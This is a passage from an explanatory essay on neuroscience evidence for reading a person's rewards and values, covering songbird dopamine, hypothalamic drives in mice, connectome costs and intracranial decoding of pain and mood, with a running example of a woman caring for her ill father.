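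The same neurons did not respond when the birds sat quietly and listened to recordings of their own song, distorted or not, which suggests that the responses did not simply reflect a dislike of the noise. The sound mattered only when it seemed to result from what the bird was doing. The researchers also attached accelerometers to the birds and found that movement did not explain the responses.

A further experiment checked whether the neurons take expectations into account. The team distorted one syllable about half of the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected values are about 0.5 and 0.8:

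| | Often distorted | Seldom distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, clean | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Change in firing, clean | +67% | +22% |
| Predicted error, distorted | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Change in firing, distorted | −59% | −63% |

The bursts fit the prediction well, but the dips hardly differ. One likely reason is that a neuron can't fire less than zero times per second, which leaves little room to represent large disappointments. This also makes it harder to recover rewards from dopamine, because the cancellation depends on measuring positive and negative errors on the same scale.

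### Watching the song improve

Distorting an adult's song is artificial, and the adult has already finished learning. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in six young finches as they practised. They recorded from Area X, a part of the basal ganglia used for singing, tracked 25 syllables, and described each rendition of a syllable with 124 acoustic features. Dopamine rose when a rendition was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than its recent attempts had been, and fell when it was further away. A model that compared each rendition with recent performance fitted the data better than one that used only the distance from a fixed target.

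The team then looked for the bird's goal in the dopamine signal. In each block of 150 renditions, they found the direction of acoustic change that went most closely with higher dopamine. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to move in that direction. This may be the nearest anyone has come to reading a learned goal from a reward signal, because the researchers did not have to define a good song first. But they found the direction in which the bird was about to improve, not a description of the finished song.

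"Closer to the adult version" is also an imperfect measure of the goal, because a bird may never sing quite as he meant to. Some other evidence links the signal to the tutor. Kasdin and colleagues found that when a young bird was adding a sound from his tutor's syllable, dopamine was higher on the renditions that included that sound. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, had earlier found that the firing of some neurons in a region connected to this circuit varied with how similar the bird's syllables were to his tutor's.

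A separate team at Duke University let young finches practise alone in soundproof rooms and reached much the same result, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is* (2025). Nautilus reports that dopamine was higher when a rendition was more mature for the bird's age. The Duke team also found that nerve fibres from song-producing areas can raise dopamine locally through another chemical, acetylcholine. Dopamine levels in Area X therefore don't reflect only the activity of the midbrain neurons.

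The evidence that dopamine causes the learning is good but incomplete. In adult finches, other researchers stimulated the dopamine fibres in Area X during high-pitched renditions of a syllable, and the birds began to sing it higher. Kasdin and colleagues say similar experiments on individual syllables are still needed in young birds.

Researchers know much less about where the brain stores the memory of the tutor's song and how it compares that memory with what the bird hears. Todd Roberts and colleagues implanted part of such a memory in young finches by using light to activate a circuit of neurons, as UT Southwestern describes. The birds later sang with the timing the researchers had chosen. But the memory of this timing must be stored somewhere beyond the pathway they stimulated, as TheScienceBreaker explains. *Correctness is its own reward* proposes a model in which one circuit could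 both memorise the song and detect errors, by learning to cancel out the tutor's song so that only mismatches get through, but nobody has yet found this circuit.

### What it would take to do this for a human ideal

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may compute other learned rewards, such as aesthetic preferences, in a similar way, with the cortex learning to recognise something and passing the result to much older reward circuits. Innate rewards begin in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Suppose the woman learned from her mother that a good daughter stays close to her parents. To trace this ideal as they traced the finch's song, researchers would have to show that her dopamine neurons respond to how well she lives up to it compared with how well she expected to.

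They would first need a way to measure how well she is doing. Acoustic features can be used to score a song, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a visit to her father comes to the ideal one. She could rate the visits herself, though her ratings would have the usual drawbacks of self-reports. Researchers would also have far fewer attempts to study, because she visits only once or twice a month, while a finch can sing a syllable 150 times in part of a day.

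Researchers would also find it hard to separate the ideal from other people's approval. The finches practised alone, but the woman's father thanks her for coming and her brother notices when she doesn't. Researchers would need to record her when nobody else could know what she had done. They would also need an equivalent of the distorted syllable, such as a false report that she had let her father down, though few ethics committees would readily approve that. They would then have to check that the same report about another family had much less effect.

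Music would be a much easier place to start. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that mistakes in playing music and in speaking produce a characteristic EEG signal. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a theory that a dip in dopamine causes this signal, but EEG cannot measure dopamine, so the signal is only indirect evidence of a dip. Some musicians play their instruments during brain surgery so that surgeons can check how the operation affects their movements. If a patient were playing an electronic keyboard, researchers could occasionally change a note and measure dopamine as it sounded, then play the same wrong note while the patient only listened. If dopamine dipped only when the patient was playing, that would be good evidence that the human reward system uses learned standards, as the finch's does.

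Even then, the musician might no longer accept the standard. As far as anyone knows, finches don't question whether their tutor's song was worth copying. But the woman might decide that her mother's idea of a good daughter was unfair, and her dopamine neurons could still respond to that standard for years.

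## Innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem

A young finch learns what to sing from his tutor, but something must first make copying him rewarding. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks that human goals also grow out of innate drives, and that the circuits for these drives lie mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two fairly small regions deep in the brain. If he is right, the search for a person's reward function should start there rather than in the orbitofrontal cortex.

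### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch. The learning subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the brain, is mainly the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is of little use at first, like that of an untrained artificial network, and it builds the world-model over a lifetime. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution set most of its wiring, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also processes sensory input itself. For example, the superior colliculus can detect a face or a sudden movement without the visual cortex.

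The problem with this division is that no genome contains a rule about job offers, yet the woman who stayed near her ill father had a sinking feeling when she thought about the new job. Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for flinching, crying or tasting something sweet.

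Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the science organisation Convergent Research, used spiders to explain the idea to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. An innate circuit might make a child flinch when something small and dark darts towards them. The predictor for flinching takes its input from the child's whole world-model, so it can learn that activity in the neurons for "spider" tends to come before a flinch. After that, hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to set off the flinch.

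In Byrnes's account, a decision then goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll take the job".
2. The predictors score the thought by the steering signals they expect to follow.
3. The steering subsystem combines these scores with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and produces an overall verdict.
4. If the verdict is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another.

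Byrnes calls this verdict "valence". Like Carruthers, he uses the word for something that steers behaviour rather than a feeling. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater isn't pleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence for someone who is cold. He also assigns valence to thoughts rather than options. The woman might find "I'll earn more by June" attractive and "I'll be four hours from Dad" repellent, although both are about the same job. A researcher measuring the job's valence would get different results depending on which thought the woman was having.

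Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence. Watching what people do therefore cannot test the theory. A better test would be whether the brain contains a single signal that plays the role of valence. He thinks mammals come close to having one, carried by particular nerve fibres, but presents this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

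For our purposes, the theory's most useful claim is that the steering subsystem can overrule what the brain has learned. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats learned to dread a cue that came before an intensely salty taste. When the rats were later short of salt, they approached the cue before they had a chance to learn that the taste was now good. A researcher who had recorded only their learned value signals would have predicted that they would avoid the cue, but knowing about the innate drive for salt could have led to the right prediction.

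### Why leave the learned part alone?

Byrnes wants to study the innate circuits partly because they contain much less to understand. He guesses that the brain's reward circuits amount to tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode. That would make them far more complicated than the reward functions in AI papers, but far simpler than a trained model with billions of parameters.

Marblestone makes a similar argument about artificial networks. If someone trained a network to predict share prices, we might never fully understand the patterns inside it, but we could still describe its architecture, learning rule, training data and what it was trained to do. He would like to describe the brain in the same way, without working out how anyone's cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

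This is a sensible way to study how people come to have values. It is less suited to finding one woman's values, because nobody has a record of her life so far, which is her training data.

### Cell types below the cortex

In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted its cells by which genes were active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reviews these atlases, which contain thousands of distinct cell populations. Deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Different parts of the cortex share largely the same cell types, while most of the small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

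The review concludes that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying existing units and the steering subsystem by adding new cell types. Marblestone's explanation is that cells in a circuit that has to work without any learning must be able to recognise the right partners to connect to, and they most likely do this through different cell types carrying different molecules.

The atlases fit Byrnes's picture, but they are weak evidence that these regions contain an elaborate reward function. The same regions control many reflexes. Swallowing, for example, requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and coordination with breathing. Much of the variety in cell types might serve reflexes like this, and counting cell types doesn't show how much of it serves rewards instead. The review is also not an independent endorsement, since its authors credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem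 concept.

### A need for company in mice

Better evidence comes from tracing particular drives. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, studied the need for company. They separated adult female mice from their siblings for up to five days, then measured how much contact the mice sought during a ten-minute reunion. The need grew with deprivation, as hunger and thirst do. Mice isolated for longer sought more contact, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

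The team then imaged neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, while mice were alone and while they were together. One group of neurons was active during isolation and fell quiet when a companion arrived. A separate group did the reverse. To find out what these neurons do, the team experimented on groups of about six to ten mice using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

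| What the light activated | Contact with other mice | Place where the light came on | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons | Increased, even in mice that had company | Avoided | Not tested this way |
| Their fibres to the lateral habenula | No change | Avoided | No change |
| Their fibres to the arcuate nucleus | No change | Not avoided | Decreased |
| Reunion neurons | Decreased in isolated mice | Preferred | Not tested this way |

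These results show that the neurons affect behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. Switching off the isolation neurons also reduced how much contact mice sought after isolation. Switching off the reunion neurons did not increase it, perhaps because the method missed some of them or because other circuits can also satisfy the need. The table also suggests that the badness of being alone and the urge to seek company depend on partly separate pathways, much as Carruthers separates the badness of fear from the impulse to run. The experiments measured badness by what the mice avoided, so they cannot show whether mice feel lonely.

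Liu and colleagues also found that mice detect company mostly by touch. Mice behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their siblings, but after three days they sought about as much contact as mice that had lived alone. Running through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times reduced mice's need for contact, while an unlined tunnel made no difference. The soft cloth reduced the activity of over 90% of the isolation neurons recorded.

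A piece of cloth can therefore partly satisfy a drive that looks, from the mouse's usual behaviour, like a drive for companions. This suggests that inferring values from innate circuits could be misleading. If people have a similar circuit, a hug from the woman's father might satisfy it, but she also cares whether he is eating properly when she isn't there, which she can't learn from touch.

The study also compared six inbred strains of mice. The FVB strain responded most strongly to isolation, and two others responded only weakly. FVB mice had about as many isolation neurons as a strain with a more moderate response, but the neurons were more active. People might likewise share the same circuit and differ in how strongly it responds, although differences between inbred strains are only a rough guide to differences between individuals.

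### Flies and people

Researchers have traced some components of reward more completely in flies. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. He thinks this arrangement could train many separate predictors. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that researchers traced taste receptors on the legs, wings, mouthparts and throat to circuits that control walking and swallowing. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (McKim et al., 2026) analyses how sensory information reaches the fly's hormone-releasing cells. These wiring maps suggest which neurons might make food attractive or repellent, but experimenters still have to manipulate the neurons to find out.

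Much less is available for people. UA.News' *Scientists create atlas of hypothalamic changes in aging and Alzheimer's disease* reports a new atlas of 614,403 cell nuclei from the hypothalamus of 17 deceased donors. The atlas describes cell types and how they change with age and disease, but not what the cells make people want. The cell analysis concentrated on three regions involved in energy balance, daily rhythms and memory, which did not include the preoptic nucleus.

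According to Mass General Brigham, 7-tesla scans of living people have confirmed nearly all the direct connections that earlier research in other mammals had found between brain areas that regulate the body. This makes it more plausible that results from mice will carry over to humans. But *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) describes cell groups for feeding, stress and social behaviour that are mixed together in the lateral hypothalamus. One voxel would contain many cells from each group, so a scan could easily show activity there without showing whether the person was hungry or anxious.

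The most direct human evidence comes from electrically stimulating patients' hypothalamus or midbrain, which has sometimes caused despair or shame. None of this work has identified a human counterpart of the mouse's isolation neurons.

### What a map would cost

Marblestone thinks technology is now making these circuits practical to study. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne note that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. They propose a five-year, $150 million project to produce five connectomes, which are maps of neurons and the synapses between them. The project would map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These species have very different social lives, so comparing them could help researchers identify which circuits produce which social instincts.

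The budget depends on expected savings from new microscopes and automated analysis. The proposal says these could soon cut the cost of a mouse connectome, once likely to be around a billion dollars, to about $30 million. Both authors lead organisations that work on such projects and were arguing for public funding, so the $30 million figure may well be optimistic.

None of the five animals is human. Marblestone told Patel that he would also like to map a human steering subsystem, along with a whole mouse brain and the brains of several other mammals. He thought a concentrated effort costing between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars could make real progress, and that doing it within ten years would take a very big push.

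A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A human hypothalamus and brainstem together take up about 30 cubic centimetres, or 60 times the volume of a mouse brain. At $30 million per mouse brain, mapping them would cost $1.8 billion. A whole human brain, which Marblestone puts at about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, would cost $30 billion at the same rate.

Even a complete wiring map would not show how strongly each synapse acts. Marblestone suggests recording activity as well, then training a model to predict the activity from the wiring. He mainly wants to learn how to design better reward functions for AI, and he accepts that the work would matter little if AI transforms the world within a few years.

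### Are adult values mostly learned?

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, thinks these researchers are looking in the wrong place for the values we care about most. Hunger and cold produce strong rewards and punishments, but most people in rich countries are fed and warm most of the time, so their innate drives reward many ways of living about equally. Millidge argues that people choose among these ways of living largely based on ideas about what one should do, which they absorb from their culture.

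In this view, values such as justice and loyalty are mainly verbal concepts in the cortex. They gain valence through praise and blame, and through association with other concepts that already seem good or bad. This could explain why people who agree about one political issue often agree about another, logically unrelated one. The cortex also sends signals to the dopamine system, so a concept could eventually become rewarding in its own right. Millidge would therefore study the medial prefrontal cortex and the brain's language areas rather than the midbrain. The proposal is speculative, as Millidge says, and relies heavily on everyday observations, such as people sometimes changing their values after a conversation.

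In comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes agreed that it is hard to work out from the brainstem what an adult in a rich country is trying to do, at a given moment or in life generally. But he denied that innate rewards matter little once someone has eaten. A well-fed person still wants to impress their friends, which Byrnes counts as a primary reward, like food. He also doubted that words are especially important, since some people find it hard to put their values into words. Millidge answered that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts more broadly, and that a drive for status can lead to very different behaviour depending on what a culture admires.

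Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than they first appear to. Byrnes gave his own wish to act with integrity as an example. He thinks social drives and his circumstances taught him that integrity was good, but he now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he knows nobody would catch him acting otherwise. This learned value no longer depends entirely on the rewards that produced it, much as Millidge describes. Some of their remaining disagreement is about AI. Millidge expects future systems to build on language models, which already learn human concepts from text. Byrnes said he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected the same.

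Millidge seems right that innate drives don't determine most of an adult's values. The mouse experiments don't contradict this, because they measured a need that builds up over hours and disappears within an hour of contact, whereas the woman's loyalty to her father has lasted for decades and doesn't disappear after a good visit.

### From people in general to one person

A full map of the drives would still be a major achievement. It would show what people find rewarding before they learn anything, and how those rewards change with the state of the body. Researchers could use it to predict that a week alone will make company more attractive to almost anyone, just as a shortage of salt changed what the rats approached. It would also narrow the range of reward functions they have to consider when explaining someone's choices.

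To apply the map to the woman, researchers would need to know how strong each of her drives is. They could not map her circuits while she is alive, so they would have to estimate the strengths from scans, genes and behaviour. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* explains that an individual's genes, history and the interaction between them shape the systems that control social behaviour. The strengths also change. Puberty and body fat, for example, can alter innate drives, according to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*.

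Knowing the exact strength of every drive would still not be enough to predict the woman's decision about the job. Suppose she had an identical twin who grew up in another family, with every drive set to the same level. Both want their parents' approval, but one learned that a good daughter stays close to home, and the other learned that a good daughter goes away and makes something of herself. Their maps would be the same, but they would make opposite decisions. To predict which twin stays, researchers would have to know what each had learned, which is the part of the brain's contents that Byrnes and Marblestone propose to leave alone.

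The map might also help us understand reflection. Byrnes suggests that people's desires about their own desires come disproportionately from a drive for social status, which would explain why someone can love the idea of studying Swahili but hate studying it. If so, the same drive could influence what the woman says a year later about why she stayed. But Byrnes rejects the idea that innate drives are crude urges opposed to a person's true self. In his account, a hunger striker's hunger and love of freedom both depend on both subsystems, even if the striker attributes the first to instinct and the second to reason. Finding an innate drive behind the woman's decision would therefore not show that her loyalty to her father was any less her own.

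## Mood and pain read from implanted electrodes

No scan can yet show how strong one person's innate drives are. But a few people have implanted electrodes that record from the same small patches of brain for weeks or months while the patients report how they feel. Studies of these patients have come closest to reading good and bad feelings in an individual. In these studies, "valence" mostly means felt valence, because researchers train the decoders on patients' reports of their pain or mood.

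### Months of pain at home

In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in four people with chronic pain that had resisted treatment. Three had pain after a stroke and one had phantom limb pain. The electrodes recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, a nearby region often linked to the unpleasantness of pain. The participants rated their pain from 0 to 10 several times a day in daily life, for 78 to 184 days, and the implant recorded 30-second samples of brain activity to go with the ratings.

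The team measured the strength of slow and fast rhythms in each recording, then fitted a separate decoder for each person to tell their higher pain ratings from their lower ones. The usual score for such a decoder, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that it ranks a random high-pain recording above a random low-pain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1.

| Participant | Recordings with a pain rating | Best AUC |
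|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 137 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 234 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 452 | 0.80 |

These are each person's best results from several combinations of brain regions, so they probably overstate the decoders' performance a little. But when the team trained the decoders on the first 70% of the recordings and tested them on the rest, the AUC was about 0.9 for everyone except the first participant, so the signals seem to have kept much the same meaning for months.

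The decoders were much worse at predicting exact pain ratings. They explained at most 10% of the variation, and some did worse than always guessing the person's average. The average rating was 7.8, so a recording that counted as "low pain" could come from someone in severe pain. At best, the decoders could detect whether someone felt worse than usual.

Orbitofrontal activity on the side of the brain opposite the pain was enough to decode the pain in all four people, although the most useful rhythms differed between them. Two participants also rated the pain's unpleasantness separately from its intensity, and the anterior cingulate was the best single region for decoding unpleasantness.

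Decoding was less successful for pain caused by applying heat to the skin. The researchers could decode it in only two people, and only with data from the cingulate. A decoder trained on chronic pain worked for heat pain in only one person. If a decoder trained on one kind of pain fails on another in the same person, we shouldn't expect it to detect the woman's distress about her father. Shirvalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have picked up arousal or attention, which tend to change along with pain.

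Reading pain from the brain may not always require surgery. Suh's *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain* describes a small study that decoded people's spontaneous pain from fMRI, though building each person's model took months of scans.

### Mood in the hospital and during recovery

Mood is harder to study because patients with suitable electrodes are usually in hospital for only a few days. For *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (2018), Sani and colleagues took more than three years to find seven people with epilepsy who had enough electrodes and had filled in a mood questionnaire about a dozen times.

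With so few reports and so many signals, a model could easily find a pattern by chance. The team's algorithm therefore selected a few informative regions, reduced their activity to a handful of numbers and related only those to mood. The researchers tested it by training on all but one report and predicting the one left out. The predictions worked in all seven people, and the selected regions were in the limbic system, a group of structures long associated with emotion. But tiredness and medication also change during a hospital stay, and a dozen reports are too few to separate their effects from those of mood.

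Other studies suggest that the signal varies from person to person. Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues found that activity linking the amygdala and hippocampus tracked self-reported mood over days (*An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*). But in *Distinct neural temporal architectures encode rapid social expressions*, limbic activity tracked mood in only 5 of 12 participants.

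Depression changes more slowly, so researchers have more time to record it. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, treated ten people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. They stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, deep in the frontal lobe, and recorded from the same place while the stimulation was briefly off. After 24 weeks, nine had improved substantially and seven were in remission.

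Usable recordings came from six people, five of whom had recovered in the usual way. A classifier trained on four of those five could tell the fifth person's first four weeks from their last four with an average AUC of 0.87. Unlike the pain decoders, it did not need to be fitted to each new person. A single marker of recovery derived from the classifier agreed with the patients' symptom scores in over 90% of weeks.

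All five people were ill at the start and well at the end, so anything that changed steadily over the six months, such as healing around the electrodes, could have helped the classifier. The sixth patient, who did well at first and then relapsed, provides a better test. The marker, developed without this patient's data, matched the symptom scores in 75% of weeks and signalled the relapse about five weeks before the scores did. This result is impressive, but it comes from one patient, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards.

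Raising the voltage also improved the marker within a week, while symptom scores showed no consistent change. The brain may begin to recover before symptoms improve, or the marker may respond partly to the stimulation itself. A marker can also track more than one condition. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describes a study of 26 patients in which one rhythm, recorded from a small brain structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, was related to both depression and passing anxiety.

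### Letting the decoder control the treatment

Researchers have begun to use decoded states to decide when to stimulate the brain. *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* (Shirvalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that began by testing different brain sites in six people over ten days in hospital. The five who got meaningful relief then received permanent implants. Each person's decoder turned the stimulation on when it detected high pain.

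*Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (Oman Observer, 2025) reports that stimulation triggered by decoded brain activity reduced average daily pain by about 60%, while sham stimulation had almost no effect. The patients did not know which they were getting. This is good evidence that the stimulated circuits affect pain, but much weaker evidence that the decoded activity causes it, because activity that only tracks pain could also be used to time the stimulation.

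The trial also did not compare this treatment with continuous stimulation or with bursts at random times, either of which might have worked just as well. Shirvalkar told the newspaper that responding to a patient's signals can help but that the trial is "not proof that it's necessary".

*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes a depression trial in which patients receive stimulation triggered by a personal neural marker in one phase and intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule in another. If the triggered stimulation works better, that will be evidence that the marker identifies moments when stimulation is useful. The approach grew out of work with a single patient, described in *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026), whose depression went into remission. Fast activity in her amygdala triggered stimulation of a different region, so the treatment did not test whether the amygdala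 activity was causing her symptoms.

The evidence is still limited. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) found only five closed-loop studies of psychiatric conditions, with one to five patients each. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (2026) reports that nobody knows the best places to record or stimulate for these conditions, and that blinded trials of ordinary deep brain stimulation have had mixed results.

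### The bad feeling after a puff of air

Moods are hard to study partly because nobody can start one at a precise moment. Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025) came close in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* by blowing puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked immediately, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer than a blink. People called the puffs unpleasant. In mice, the partial closure built up over eight puffs and faded slowly afterwards, and the mice became less interested in rewards.

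The team recorded from electrodes in seven epilepsy patients and from thousands of single neurons in mice. In both species, a fast signal spread across much of the brain, followed by a slower, lasting one. The team then gave both species ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. The blink and the fast signal largely remained, but the lasting signal and the longer eye closure shrank. People still noticed the puffs, but one person found them more entertaining than unpleasant.

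A simple model of the lasting signal fits these results. Suppose each puff adds one unit of activity, and a fraction *a* of the existing activity survives until the next puff. After eight puffs, the level is

(1 − a⁸) / (1 − a).

If *a* is 0.8, the activity reaches about 4.2 units. If a drug lowers *a* to 0.3, the activity reaches only 1.4, although every puff still adds the same amount. These numbers are invented, but Kauvar and colleagues found they could explain the effect of different doses in much this way, by changing only how fast the activity decayed.

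The neuroscientist Nicole Rust told The Transmitter, in *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people*, that the method removes a bottleneck in research on emotion. It does let researchers trigger a feeling at a known time and partly switch it off again. But the lasting activity may not be specific to bad feelings. In mice, ketamine also shortened the brain's response to a neutral sound, which suggests that the drug affects how long the brain holds on to many kinds of information. Testing an equally startling but pleasant stimulus would help show how much of the signal reflects unpleasantness and how much reflects arousal.

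### Liking and wanting

Even a perfect signal of pleasure would not show what someone is motivated to get. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Researchers can put sugar in a rat's mouth and use these facial reactions to measure liking, without requiring the rat to seek the sugar.

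| Experiment | Liking (facial reactions) | Wanting (seeking or eating) |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying nearly all of a rat's dopamine supply to the striatum | Normal | Almost gone |
| Raising dopamine in mice by altering a gene | Normal | Increased |
| Opioid drug in a small "hotspot" of a rat's nucleus accumbens | Increased | Increased |
| Same drug elsewhere in the nucleus accumbens | Not increased | Increased |

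Rats without dopamine would starve next to a bowl of food, yet they still seemed to enjoy sugar when someone put it in their mouths. In a more recent experiment, Berridge's laboratory stimulated neurons in the amygdala whenever rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. Some of the rats kept returning to touch the rod, though they probably didn't like it.

The main weakness is the measure of liking. Rats make these faces even when surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the higher brain, so a face alone doesn't prove that a rat feels pleasure. But human evidence points the same way. In a 2006 study of people with Parkinson's disease who took their dopamine medication compulsively, the amount of dopamine released in part of the striatum correlated with how much they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

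If Berridge is right, a reward function recovered from dopamine neurons might capture what draws a person in but not what they enjoy. Byrnes's "valence", which determines whether a thought persists, is closer to wanting, while the pain and mood decoders are trained on reports of something closer to liking. In ordinary life, people can want things they don't like. The woman might check her work email every evening, enjoy none of it and wish she could stop.

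### Does valence have a location?

If one region of the brain represented good and bad, researchers would know where to put the electrodes. In 2016 Lindquist and colleagues looked for such a region by combining 397 brain-imaging studies with 6,827 participants. They compared three possibilities:

- One system represents the whole range, with activity rising or falling steadily from bad to good.
- Separate systems represent good and bad.
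- A shared set of regions takes part in both, in ways that vary with the situation.

They found little support for the first two possibilities. Regions such as the amygdala and anterior insula were active during both pleasant and unpleasant experiences, as the third predicts.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who co-wrote the study, has a broader theory that would explain this. She thinks the brain constructs an emotion by interpreting sensations from the body using concepts learned from experience. A racing heart might become fear in one setting and excitement in another. If she is right, two instances of fear in the same person need not share a pattern of brain activity, so there would be no fixed signature of fear to find.

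Recordings from single neurons seem to contradict this. In 2006, Paton and colleagues taught monkeys that some pictures came before juice and others before an air puff. Some amygdala neurons responded more to the juice pictures, and others to the air-puff pictures. When the researchers swapped the outcomes, many neurons changed their responses to match. In 2015, Namburi and colleagues used light to activate amygdala neurons in mice. The mice worked to get more light when it activated neurons that connect to the nucleus accumbens, but avoided it when it activated neurons that connect to another part of the amygdala.

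Both sets of findings can be right. The two kinds of neuron are mixed together, so a voxel containing both would be active whether things were going well or badly. Lindquist's team limited their conclusion to activity that brain imaging can measure. The mouse experiments are evidence that some neurons are specialised for valence, but they don't show that the same neurons respond to everything good or bad in a person's life, from a sour drink to an ill parent.

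Stimulating human brains directly does not reveal a single centre either. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) covers 500 epilepsy patients with about 10,000 electrode contacts. It excluded responses that might have come from seizure activity and found only 85 contacts, scattered across many regions, that produced an emotion. Thirty-seven produced happiness, 35 fear and the rest anxiety or depression. Doctors placed the electrodes where they suspected seizures, so the study did not sample the brain evenly. But the results fit the view of Maryam Shanechi, who led the 2018 mood study and told USC Viterbi that many sites represent mood together.

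The lack of a common location might not matter much for a study of one person. The pain researchers only needed a useful signal within each participant, and they found one in each. The lack of a common location would matter more if the person could not report their feelings, because researchers would have to rely on signals learned from other people.

### The limits of asking people how they feel

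The pain and mood decoders inherit the faults of the ratings and questionnaires they were trained on. Some of these faults are random, as when a person rates the same pain 6 in the morning and 7 in the afternoon. If a share R of the variation in someone's ratings reflects real changes in feeling and the rest is random error, even a perfect decoder will have a correlation of only √R with the ratings, or 0.8 when R is 0.64. More ratings would help, just as repeated scans do.

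Systematic errors in self-reports are worse than random ones. If a patient always understates her sadness because she thinks she ought to cope, a decoder trained on her ratings will learn to understate it too, and more data will make it reproduce the understatement more accurately. The decoder also learns how she uses the scale. If she gives a 7 to the same level of sadness that her brother gives a 4, comparing the outputs of two accurate decoders would not show which of them suffers more.

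When a decoder and a patient's report disagree, researchers need other evidence to decide which is right. In a study by Alagapan and colleagues, one patient's brain marker showed recovery well before the symptom scores did. The psychiatrist's notes and the individual questions showed that anxiety had raised the total score while the core symptoms of depression had not worsened. This suggests that researchers can sometimes use a brain marker to correct a questionnaire score, but in this case they needed a psychiatrist's assessment to establish that the marker was right.

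Facial expressions might offer another check. The same team could tell each patient's ill weeks from their well weeks using video of their face, with an average AUC of 0.95, but needed a separate classifier for each patient. In the study of 12 people mentioned earlier, facial expressions did not consistently indicate mood across participants.

### Why a feeling is a poor guide to values

If researchers solved all these problems and could read the woman's feelings at every moment, they would find that visiting her father often makes her miserable. He is in pain, the journey is long, and she leaves worried. She would feel much better during an evening at home with a film. Someone who treated these readings as her values would advise her to visit less, and she would be right to ignore that advice, because feeling good is not why she visits.

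Feelings also affect decisions that have nothing to do with what caused them. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state and risky choice* (2022) reports on 30 patients with implanted electrodes who answered quiz questions and, in between, chose between safe and risky options. Being told whether they had answered correctly changed their mood, and with it their willingness to take risks, although the quiz had no bearing on the choices. If the woman had received the job offer on the day her football team won a final, she might have felt better about moving without caring any less about her father.

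Depression separates feelings from values for much longer. If she became depressed, she might feel nothing when her father opened the door and still make the journey every other weekend. A marker like the one Alagapan's team developed might show when she fell ill and when she began to recover, but it would not explain why she kept visiting him in between.

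## Inferring an agent's beliefs and rewards from its choices

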